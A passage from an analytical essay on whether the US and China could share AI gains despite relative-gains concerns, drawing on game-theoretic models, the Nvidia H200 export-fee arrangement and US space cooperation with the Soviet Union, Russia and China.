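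Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows growing concern, but most of it is from 2023 and 2024, and none of it shows how a government would weigh a catastrophe against winning. They also assume in their model that the cost is the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs for later work.

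Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. They point out one benefit of this, which is that a government that does not believe in superintelligence is less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. But such a government also has less reason to limit its own development of the technology.

Donald Trump's statements on AI risk have been inconsistent. Brundage and Werner were encouraged when he spoke in January 2025 of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away". On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he had softened his position, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).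 On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The change from "hoax" to guardrails matters because a president who saw no danger would have no reason to accept a relative loss to reduce it. But his condition about China limits the loss he would accept. He was also talking about rules for AI, which the United States could adopt without helping China. Nothing he said in those weeks suggests he sees the danger as a reason to share American models.

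Xi's public position has been steadier. His call in Shenzhen for coordination against safety risks is consistent with the September agreement to discuss them, but neither shows how much danger Chinese leaders see.

Public statements about the risk of catastrophe are weak evidence of what either government believes. A state that is behind in AI has reason to sound worried, because shared rules might stop its rival from getting further ahead. A state that is ahead has reason to sound calm if it expects to bargain over restraint, because admitting fear invites its rival to ask for more.

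## Can side payments or linked deals offset the loss?

A leader that objects to the laggard's larger gain could ask the laggard for money to make up the difference. This side payment narrows the gap by twice its amount, because it raises the leader's gain and lowers the laggard's.

### How small the payment can be

In Grieco's formula, a state subtracts from its own gain k times the amount by which its partner gains more. If the laggard pays the leader S, the leader's gain rises from V to V + S and the laggard's falls from W to W − S. The leader's utility becomes

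U = (V + S) − k[(W − S) − (V + S)] = V − k(W − V) + S(1 + 2k)

Each point the laggard pays the leader is worth 1 to the leader as income and another 2k because it narrows the gap by 2 points. At k = 2, the drug-research deal (10 points for the leader, 16 for the laggard) was worth −2 to the leader. Each point of payment adds 5 to that value, so a payment of 0.4 points offsets the loss and is enough to make the deal acceptable.

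Even a much more worried leader, with k = 10, needs a payment of only about 2.4. It never needs more than 3, because that payment leaves both sides with 13 and closes the gap. The laggard also prefers 13 to nothing. In theory, then, two states can split any divisible joint gain so that both accept. A payment of 3 also works in the illustration of Powell's model, because two equally rich states had no reason to attack each other.

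However, a side payment or linked deal can offset the loss only if the transfer creates a joint gain to split. If handing over a model reduced the leader's security by 20 points and gave the laggard 16 points of benefit, the laggard could not offer enough to make up for the loss. A leader that expects its AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage may see every transfer this way.

### Why a price may be hard to set for AI

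The leader gives a model once, but a large payment may come in instalments. Suppose the laggard promises 3 points over ten years and stops after the first 0.3. At k = 2 the deal is then worth −0.5 to the leader, which can't take the model back. Payment in advance would solve this, but the leader might then deliver a crippled model. A neutral party could hold the money until the laggard had tested what it received. That works for cash, but not for years of access to hospital records or a promise about how the laggard will use the model.

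Money may also be harder to convert into power than AI. In the extreme case, a payment of S adds to the leader's income but does nothing to restore its position, so the leader's utility rises by S instead of S(1 + 2k). The leader then needs much larger payments in the drug-research deal.

| k | Payment needed if money restores the leader's position | Payment needed if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
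| 4 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 50 |

A laggard that cares only about its own gain will pay at most 16, so in the right-hand column the deal fails once the leader's k exceeds 4.3. A laggard that cared as much about power as the leader does would pay more, because it would be buying power too, so the problem arises when the leader values power more than the laggard does. In practice money buys some power, so real cases lie between the two columns. Where the leader falls between them depends on how quickly it can turn cash into defences.

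The size of the gains is also unknown beforehand. If the leader settles for 0.4 and the laggard turns out to gain 25 instead of 16, the leader's utility is −18. The two could instead agree that the laggard will pay half of any extra gain, which would leave them equal in every case, but someone would have to measure that gain. Accounts would show a hospital's savings but not a better method of breaking into power stations, and the laggard would have an incentive to understate both.

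### When the leader pays the laggard

Money could also flow the other way, with the leader paying the laggard to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* mainly studies a bargain in which the leader shares older discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint, but it also tests a version with cash. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and keep racing. The problem with regular payments is that the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none, so the gap widens and the leader has less and less to fear from the laggard.

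Suppose the laggard would give up racing even without payment once it was six discoveries behind, so the leader would stop paying at that point. A laggard five behind therefore expects the payments to end with the leader's next discovery, and prefers to start racing while it still can. The leader foresees this and stops paying at a gap of four, which gives the laggard a reason to race at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the first payment, so the two never make the deal.

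The speed of discovery matters a good deal. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, the last stage before the payments stop lasts 2.5 periods on average. At 2 per cent it lasts 50, and the laggard may be content to keep collecting them. Stafford and Trager found that sharing knowledge succeeds where cash fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. Sharing holds the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race and the leader still has a reason to keep its word. When transformative AI is far off, the laggard also gets many years of shared technology before it loses the race.

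AI advances quickly enough to meet the first condition. The second seems less likely to hold in late 2026 than it did when Stafford and Trager wrote in 2022. A laggard that expected the race to end within a few years would get little in return for giving up its chance of winning.

Cash does better in some other cases, since the model includes examples where both kinds of deal work and some where only cash does. A widening gap also makes it less likely that an unexpected event will tempt the laggard back into the race. This reassures the leader, but the laggard might see it as the main drawback.

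Stafford and Trager mention a third form of compensation, in which the laggard uses the leader's models over the internet without learning how they work. They do not model it, but it would probably resemble cash, because the leader could cut off access at any time.

### Joining two negotiations

Governments often find it embarrassing to pay a rival, or to take its money for something sensitive. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that when an open side payment is politically impossible, governments can use issue linkage instead, joining two negotiations so that a gain in one offsets a loss in the other.

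Suppose China also offers to guarantee supplies of rare-earth minerals, in a deal worth 16 to the United States and 10 to China. If both states have a k of 2 and the deals are offered separately, the United States will refuse the drug-research deal and China will refuse the minerals deal. Together the two deals give each side 26, so both will accept the package.

Linkage can also make cheating less attractive. Take a continuing agreement to exchange AI models that gives each side 3 points a year if both comply, 9 in the year it cheats and 1 a year after that. By the same reasoning as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state will comply only if its discount factor is at least 0.75. If the minerals agreement pays 3, 4 and 1, it needs only 0.33. Once the two are linked, a state that cheats will cheat on both at once, and the threshold is

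(13 − 6)/(13 − 2) = 0.64

A state with a discount factor of 0.7 would break the AI agreement if it stood alone but would keep the linked pair. However, a state with a discount factor of 0.5, which would have kept the minerals agreement alone, breaks both when they are linked. Tying AI to a working arrangement in trade or arms control could therefore bring that arrangement down. When the AI agreement is a single transfer of model weights, linkage adds a continuing flow of benefits that the leader can stop if the laggard misbehaves.

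Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) examines linked deals, including links between a government's dealings abroad and its dealings with its own public. In one case, the domestic side caused most of the trouble. The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945 and kept important military bases there. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon agreed to return the islands to Japan, and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately promised to limit Japanese textile exports, which Nixon had pledged to curb in his election campaign. But Sato could not win the support of Japan's textile industry and trade ministry. Japan agreed to the limits only in October 1971, after Washington had threatened to impose quotas on its own. Okinawa returned to Japanese rule in May 1972, with the American bases still in place.

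The linkage did produce a deal covering both trade and security, but the two sides were allies, and it still took two years and a threat. A Chinese or American president who gave up something at home in return for AI would face similar resistance, and a secret promise would be even harder to keep with a rival than with an ally.

### Benefits that do not carry power

If money can't make up for lost power, the leader could try to share things that give the laggard little power. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use AI's benefits in negotiations, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it significantly. According to the essay, the line is blurry because enough money, given irrevocably, also becomes power.

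The essay lists many ways for a leader to share AI's benefits while limiting what it gives away. The leader could share a narrow model for health care instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations old. It could also keep the model on its own servers, monitor the recipient's use, limit the model's speed, and cut off access if necessary. In one suggested trade, the leader would give a competitor AI for defensive purposes in exchange for a promise to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights.

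In Grieco's terms, these measures reduce the part of W that worries the leader. They also reduce what the laggard receives, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that benefits alone probably would not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China could worry that the United States would later break the agreement and leave it with little in return for its restraint. The essay therefore argues that power-sharing should be open to negotiation, which fully restores the relative gains problem. Few concessions may be both safe for the leader to offer and valuable enough to secure real restraint.

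The essay recommends making promises believable through small reversible steps, outside inspection, and valuables held in escrow that a state would forfeit by breaking its word. It concedes that these measures may not bind a state close to a decisive advantage. This is a more general form of Stafford and Trager's problem with cash, because the leader's promise becomes less believable just when the laggard most needs to rely on it.

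*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sets out three broad options. The paper is mainly about sharing with poorer countries, so the last two columns below apply its options to a rival.

| Option | Examples | Likely effect on the leader's margin | Can the leader withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share resources for developing AI | Computing power, data, skilled people, training methods | Large, especially for methods | Rented computing yes, knowledge no |
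| Share access to AI systems | Applications, access over the internet, open models | Small for restricted access, large for an open frontier model | Online access yes, an open model no |
| Share financial proceeds | A portion of company profits or tax revenue | Small unless the sums are very large | Future payments only |

Dennis and colleagues expect any of these to face five difficulties. Markets may spread the benefits anyway, the parties' interests may conflict, wider access may increase the risks, leading states may hold back for strategic reasons, and a powerful state may use what it shares to coerce the recipient. Coercion matters to a rival as much as to a poor country. China would have good reason to distrust an American AI service that its hospitals depended on, however generous the terms.

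The leading states' strategic reluctance is the relative gains problem, and Dennis and colleagues treat it as a constraint on benefit sharing rather than a problem that benefit sharing would solve. Later work has continued to focus on poorer countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the danger that AI development will exclude billions of people, especially outside rich countries. Sharing with poorer countries raises much less concern about relative gains, because few of them could threaten the leader.

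### Selling advanced chips to China

The closest thing to a real side payment is the US government's fee on sales of AI chips to China. Chips, unlike a model, can arrive in batches as the buyer pays, which removes the timing problem.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It relented in August, after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December it announced that it would also allow sales of the more powerful Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

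Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the bargaining to two congressional committees a year later. By his account, Trump opened at 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25 (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Huang also said that Nvidia would have struggled to make a profit at 50 per cent (BigGo Finance, *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*, 2026).

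The government collects the money indirectly, through a 25 per cent tariff it imposed in January 2026 on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) does not mention sales to China, and the tariff exempts chips that help build up the American technology industry. But the tariff can apply to chips that a company imports and then re-exports to China, as the National Law Review explains. Chips made abroad have to enter the United States before going to China because the export rules require an American laboratory to test them first.

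Those rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, used to presume it would refuse such sales but now judges each application separately. A seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and it may send China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. One stated aim is to keep the recipient country's advanced computing capability from exceeding America's in a way that would harm American security. This is a relative gains test written into regulation, and it limits what China gets rather than charging more for it.

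### Did the fee buy anything?

Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected to the first agreement in 2025, saying that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". Cameron reports that after Huang's testimony, Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of putting national security up for sale. Both were arguing that money can't compensate for this kind of loss.

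Republicans worried too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (19 November 2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the government had approved more than 879,000. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s.

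At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those H200s would sell for $17.4 billion, and the US government's 25 per cent share would be about $4.4 billion, or roughly half a per cent of the annual American military budget. An H200 has more memory than the older H100 but about the same raw computing speed, so the approved H200s would give China about seven times the present computing power of Huawei's large data centre at Horinger. Washington would find it hard to regain that much of its lead by spending the fee.

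The fee is also an unusual side payment because Nvidia pays it rather than China. China pays more only to the extent that Nvidia raises its prices to cover the fee. Otherwise, the money moves from an American company to the American government, and the gap between the two countries doesn't change. China compensates the United States as a whole through the price it pays for the chips, and the fee mostly determines which Americans receive the money.

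Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He gave only absolute gains as reasons and did not mention relative losses. He may have put little weight on China's gain, or thought that an older chip would give China little. Either would explain the sale even if the fee was not compensation for a relative loss.

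Very few of the chips have reached China. The released licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In August Nvidia reported that H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. It still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

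Beijing was part of the reason, as Chinese officials first blocked H200 imports and then let in small numbers, according to BigGo Finance. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese buyers need an import licence from their own government as well as Washington's approval, and that most of each company's American allowance has to stay outside the mainland. China probably wants to protect its own chipmakers and avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Under Grieco's formula, the state that is behind would welcome a purchase that narrowed the gap, but the formula counts only the gains from the deal, not the risk that they will stop.

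Washington has meanwhile barred Nvidia from selling its best chips, the newer Blackwell and Rubin, to China, although Huang told Congress that the company would pay the same 25 per cent on Blackwell if the government asked. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on renting such chips in other countries.

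Congress may soon take the decision away from the president. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the sponsors of three export-control bills secured the final senator's consent they needed to add them to the annual defence bill. One of the three would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, regardless of price.

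## What does space cooperation between rivals show?

Congress has banned cooperation with China before, whatever the terms. Since 2011, it has barred NASA, the American space agency, from working bilaterally with China. Yet NASA docked a spacecraft with a Soviet one during the Cold War and still shares a space station with Russia. Rockets that launch satellites need much the same engines and guidance as long-range missiles, so in each case the US government had to weigh a joint gain against the risk of helping a rival's military.

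### A docking system that each side built for itself

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement to develop compatible docking systems and test them in orbit in 1975, on a joint flight called the Apollo–Soyuz Test Project. At the time, American and Soviet spacecraft could not dock with each other, so neither country could rescue the other's crew.

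Docking mechanisms at the time usually had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other. The new system had two matching halves, either of which could take the active role. Engineers agreed on specifications for the parts that had to meet, and each country then built its own half without having to learn how the other built its rockets. *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project, reports that some Americans found the Soviet mechanism more complex than their own but "sophisticated". According to NASA, communication was harder than the engineering because the two sides had very different ideas about how to design and fly a spacecraft.

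The Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft needed only minor changes, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report*. The main addition was an American-built airlock between them, because Apollo's cabin held low-pressure oxygen and Soyuz's held ordinary air. According to NASA, the two spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for nearly two days, while three astronauts and two cosmonauts carried out five joint experiments.

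The Soviets were more open than usual, but not completely. In August 1974 a two-man crew on Soyuz 15 came home without docking with a Soviet space station. This worried the Americans, whose astronauts would dock with a Soyuz the following year. *The Partnership* recounts that General Vladimir Shatalov told reporters in Houston the flight had tested automatic docking for future supply craft. In fact, the crew had meant to board the station, which was military, but the docking equipment had failed.

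American critics feared that Soviet engineers would pick up valuable methods from NASA. The design of the Apollo-Soyuz project limited what they could learn, and so did its timing, because the Apollo spacecraft they saw up close was making its last flight. A state that lags in AI might similarly receive an older model.

Ten years later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the whole record in *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985). It found that cooperation had produced real scientific gains in some areas and had given the United States a better view of the Soviet programme. It also expected technology transfer to remain a major concern however small the project, because officials would disagree about what was militarily sensitive and who should decide. Because the Soviet Union was already working with other Western countries, controls strict enough to stop the flow of information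 might isolate the United States from the rest of the world's space scientists.

US-Soviet space cooperation lapsed mainly because of Soviet conduct unrelated to space. *Soviet space cooperation* calls the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan a "watershed event" that damaged relations between the two countries, including their joint space projects. In 1982 the United States let the 1972 agreement expire in response to martial law in Poland. The joint flight under that agreement had been largely symbolic, so cooperation was easy to give up. In October 1984 President Ronald Reagan signed a resolution in favour of renewing cooperation, and a new agreement followed in 1987.

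### Paying Russia to stay in space

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States worried more that others might hire Russian rocket engineers than that those engineers might learn from Americans. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) describes American intelligence warnings that "Third World dictatorships" might buy the services of Russian weapons scientists. Russia had also agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, which the United States considered a breach of international limits on missile exports. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the technology. That December the United States and its partners invited Russia to join the International Space Station.

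The American government also wanted to support President Boris Yeltsin's reforms and bring hard currency into the Russian economy. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Russia Joins Space Station Project; U.S. Shuttle to Include Cosmonaut* said that many of the deals signed that month were meant to help Russia "convince the West it is not a black hole".

One of those deals was a $400 million contract that NASA and the Russian Space Agency completed in June 1994. Under it, NASA paid about $100 million a year until 1997 for equipment and services, including up to ten Space Shuttle dockings with the Mir space station, according to NASA. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* reports that NASA bought nearly $650 million of Russian goods and services in all in the fiscal years 1994 to 1997. That was only about 1 per cent of NASA's budget.

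This was a side payment from the leader to a weakened rival, partly in return for restraint. It was paid in instalments, and Russia had expertise to sell, since its cosmonauts had far more experience of long stays in orbit than American astronauts did. The partnership also helped NASA in Congress. In June 1993 the House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the station, 216 to 215. A year later, after Russia had joined, the station survived by more than a hundred votes.

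Logsdon and Millar list helping Russia to keep its human space programme, an emblem of its great-power status, among Washington's reasons for cooperating. That aim is hard to reconcile with concern about relative gains. In Grieco's formula, a state that welcomes its partner's gain for its own sake has a negative k. But Washington was also guarding its position against other countries. One question for Logsdon and Millar's reviewers was whether cooperation had kept Russian technology away from competitors, including American allies.

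The reviewers, ten specialists who met in December 2000, thought the policy had partly worked. Some of Russia's leading rocket companies had shifted their main effort from weapons to civilian products for Western customers, and the money had helped keep missile specialists from moving abroad. But Russian firms had also made deals with Iraq, Iran and India in the 1990s, and one reviewer described a continuing struggle between the two tendencies. NASA paid for the assessment but let the editors choose the reviewers and write the conclusions. Congress was less satisfied, and in 2000 it restricted NASA's payments to Russia because of Russian help to Iran. In 2005 it had to relax the rule so that NASA could keep buying seats on Soyuz.

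From the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Soyuz, and the price of a seat rose to more than $80 million. The United States had initially paid Russia, the weaker partner, to keep its space program going, and later came to depend on that program.

The station has nevertheless outlasted most other cooperation with Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Space Agency ended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia, and Russia stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States. Russian officials threatened to leave the station as well. Yet in July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, and in 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028. An American astronaut flew on a Soyuz in November 2025.

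The station's design helps explain why. The Russian section has the engines that keep it in orbit, and the American section supplies much of the electricity. Carrying on alone would be difficult and expensive for either side.

### Satellites on Chinese rockets

American space cooperation with China began with commercial launches. In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let American companies launch their satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap. The rockets were also unreliable, and failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996 destroyed satellites built by the American companies Hughes and Loral. Insurers and customers wanted to know what had gone wrong, and engineers from the two companies helped to find out.

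A House committee led by Christopher Cox investigated whether this had helped China's missile programme. The Cox Report, which the committee approved unanimously and published in edited form in May 1999, concluded that Loral and Hughes had passed on information without the required licences. The committee believed the information had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could also improve missiles. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million. Neither settlement established how much Chinese missiles had improved. Stanford scholars, in an assessment edited by Michael May, criticised the report's inflammatory language and found some of its claims poorly supported.

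Of all the knowledge in these cases, this was the easiest to convert to military use. The satellites stayed in American custody until launch, under guard and in sealed containers. The danger came from explaining a failure, because the explanation could also apply to a missile.

Congress had already moved commercial satellites onto the State Department's list of controlled military goods in October 1998. The new rules took effect in March 1999 and in practice ended launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. They also covered American parts in other countries' satellites. A European manufacturer responded by building satellites it advertised as free of those parts, and China launched several. In 2013 Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to looser controls but kept the ban on sending them to China.

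### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

The Wolf Amendment takes its name from Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who wrote it in 2011 while he chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA. It is a condition on spending, which Congress has renewed every year. The 2026 version appears in the Congressional Record (2026) as section 526 of a spending bill. It bars NASA and the White House science office from using that year's money to

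- develop or carry out any bilateral policy, programme, order or contract to work with China or a Chinese-owned company, or
- host official Chinese visitors at NASA facilities.

The first ban does not apply if Congress passes a later law that specifically authorises the activity. Either ban also does not apply if NASA or the science office, after consulting the FBI, certifies that the activity poses "no risk" of giving China technology, data or other information with implications for national or economic security. The certification must also state that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. Congress and the FBI must receive the certification at least 30 days in advance. Work with China in larger multinational groups remains legal.

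The "no risk" test is stricter than Grieco's formula at any value of k. Even a state that cares only about relative gains would accept a deal that helped it more than its partner. Under the certification rule, a small chance of passing on something sensitive is enough to block the activity, however large the American gain.

NASA has read the ban broadly. Its grant rules cover work in which no money changes hands, and since 2021 it has counted Chinese universities as part of "China". The law's wording does not directly support that reading, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026).

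### Lunar samples and the ban in 2026

China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back 1,731 grams of rock and soil from the Moon in 2020. In late 2023 China invited foreign scientists to apply to borrow some, and the journalist Leonard David reported that it received 24 applications from 11 countries and international organisations. That November, NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, certified to Congress that NASA-funded researchers could apply, though SpaceNews reported that he still supported the general restrictions.

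NASA and the Chinese space agency then failed to agree on the terms of a loan. The ban on NASA funding applied again, so Stony Brook University paid for its scientist's work, according to the university's *Stony Brook Researcher Granted Access to Rare Lunar Samples*. In April 2025 China announced that seven institutions in six countries would get samples. Two of them, Stony Brook and Brown, were American, even though the restrictions had kept Chinese researchers from getting NASA's own Moon samples (Science, 2025).

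NASA obtained an exemption from the Wolf Amendment to borrow moon dust from China, but the two countries' space agencies still could not complete the loan. American scientists wanted the material, and it has no obvious military use. Chinese officials blame American law for such failures, and KTVZ's *NASA administrator weighs in on China's historic lunar far side samples* quotes one who called laws such as the Wolf Amendment the "root cause" of obstacles to cooperation. Since NASA already had its exemption, the law cannot fully explain this failure.

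Congress has been pressing for stricter enforcement. *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, which the House Select Committee on China published in May 2026, found that NASA had made fewer than 50 certifications since 2011. The committee also identified hundreds of papers from the previous ten years that acknowledged NASA support and appeared to come from bilateral work with Chinese institutions. These papers are only possible violations. Ropes & Gray gives the example of a researcher who does all the work in the United States, then moves to a Chinese university before the paper appears and lists both employers.

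A bill described in PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* would make a similar ban permanent, with narrow exceptions. The White House budget office has proposed a much wider rule that would in effect extend the ban to all federally funded science. Under this rule, an American university could not use federal money for joint AI safety research with a Chinese one. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which relies on a *Washington Post* report, said in August that the rule would take effect in December. The proposal had drawn almost half a million public comments, and about 88 per cent of the 50,000 that the *Post* analysed were negative.

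### Did the ban protect a lead or push China to build alone?

According to a common account, exclusion made China self-reliant. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) says the United States passed the Wolf Amendment, so China "built its own" station, Tiangong. Tiangong could become the only permanently crewed station in orbit if the International Space Station retires around 2030 and no commercial replacement is ready. China has also brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon and plans a permanent lunar settlement by 2040, according to CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026).

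The dates don't fit this account very well. China's human spaceflight programme began in 1992 with a space station as its long-term goal. The government approved the present station in September 2010, seven months before the Wolf Amendment became law, and launched a small test laboratory in September 2011. The law did not start the project, though it may have strengthened Chinese supporters of self-reliance and it made changing course later much harder. Earlier American decisions to keep China out of the International Space Station are a more plausible cause.

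There is also little evidence that the ban preserved an American lead. China completed Tiangong in 2022, 22 years after the first crew moved into the International Space Station. It might have learned faster as a partner, but it also started later and had less money for much of that time. The House committee cites a University of Delaware professor who helped lead a NASA-funded project and was also the scientific lead for a Chinese radar satellite. The committee says the two periods of work appear to have overlapped and asks whether American-funded research helped the satellite. This case is a reason to worry about leaks, but it doesn't show how much more China would have gained without the law.

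China also had another supplier, Russia, which agreed in 1995 to sell it spacecraft technology, including life-support equipment and docking systems. China's Shenzhou crew capsule closely resembles Soyuz, and its docking mechanism follows the basic design that Soviet engineers developed for Apollo–Soyuz. The United States was paying Russia during those years to keep its experts from working for other countries, but the payments did not prevent this sale.

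The ban has probably kept some useful knowledge from China without changing the course of its space programme. It also deprived the United States of a source of information about China's progress. CNN reports that Chinese secrecy makes it hard to know which country is ahead, and the Office of Technology Assessment had listed better knowledge of the Soviet programme as a benefit of cooperation. But the House committee says China tightly controls foreign access, so a partnership might have revealed less than Apollo–Soyuz did.

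### Why some projects went ahead

| Case | Possible military use | Gap at the time | Benefit to Americans | Politics in Washington | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo–Soyuz | Very little | United States ahead after its Moon landings | A possible rescue system and a public sign of better relations | Nixon wanted to ease tension with Moscow | One flight |
| Space station with Russia | Little that Russia lacked | Russia ahead in long stays in orbit but short of money | A more capable station and fewer engineers for hire | The station needed votes | Still operating |
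| Launches on Chinese rockets | High, when Americans explained failures | United States well ahead | Cheap launches and satellite sales | Scandal over the companies' conduct | Ended after 1999 |
| NASA and China since 2011 | Ranges from none to high | Narrowing | Lunar samples and scientific data | Both parties wary of China | Mostly barred |

Convertibility explains the contrast between the docking system and the rocket failures. The station with Russia is a harder case because its builders also made missile parts. But Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads and the missiles to carry them, so American money could not add much to the threat Russia posed. In the 1990s, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the United States, so making them more reliable would have mattered more. This pattern fits Powell's argument about when force is worth using.

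There is no simple rule linking the capability gap between rivals to whether they cooperate. Washington cooperated in 1975, when it was ahead, and in 1993, when each side was ahead in different areas. The 1993 arrangement lasted longer, probably because each partner kept getting something it could not easily replace.

Domestic politics matters most in the case of the lunar samples, which convertibility cannot explain. A ban written for dangerous technology also covers harmless science, and a politician gains little from defending an exception for China. Nobody can say how much each condition contributed, because there are only four cases and several conditions often changed together.

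### A docking ring and a file of weights

Apollo–Soyuz worked because the two sides could share a docking system without sharing their rockets. The closest equivalents in AI are common formats for reporting incidents and agreed methods for testing models, which two governments could share without revealing how they train their models. Model weights cannot be divided this way, so a state that shares them hands over the capability itself.

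Russia was also poor when it joined the space station and needed customers for its rocket industry, whereas China's AI companies already have customers. Washington has no comparable fear that unemployed Chinese AI researchers will go to work for a more dangerous government.

The International Space Station is a better precedent for a joint AI laboratory, because each partner built its own modules and kept most of its designs to itself. The partners also depend on each other's engines and electricity every day, which gives them a reason to keep cooperating. Two states that each held a copy of the same model would not have that reason. A joint laboratory could create similar dependence if one country supplied the chips and the other the power stations, and the model's weights stayed locked inside the building. Researchers could still take their knowledge home.
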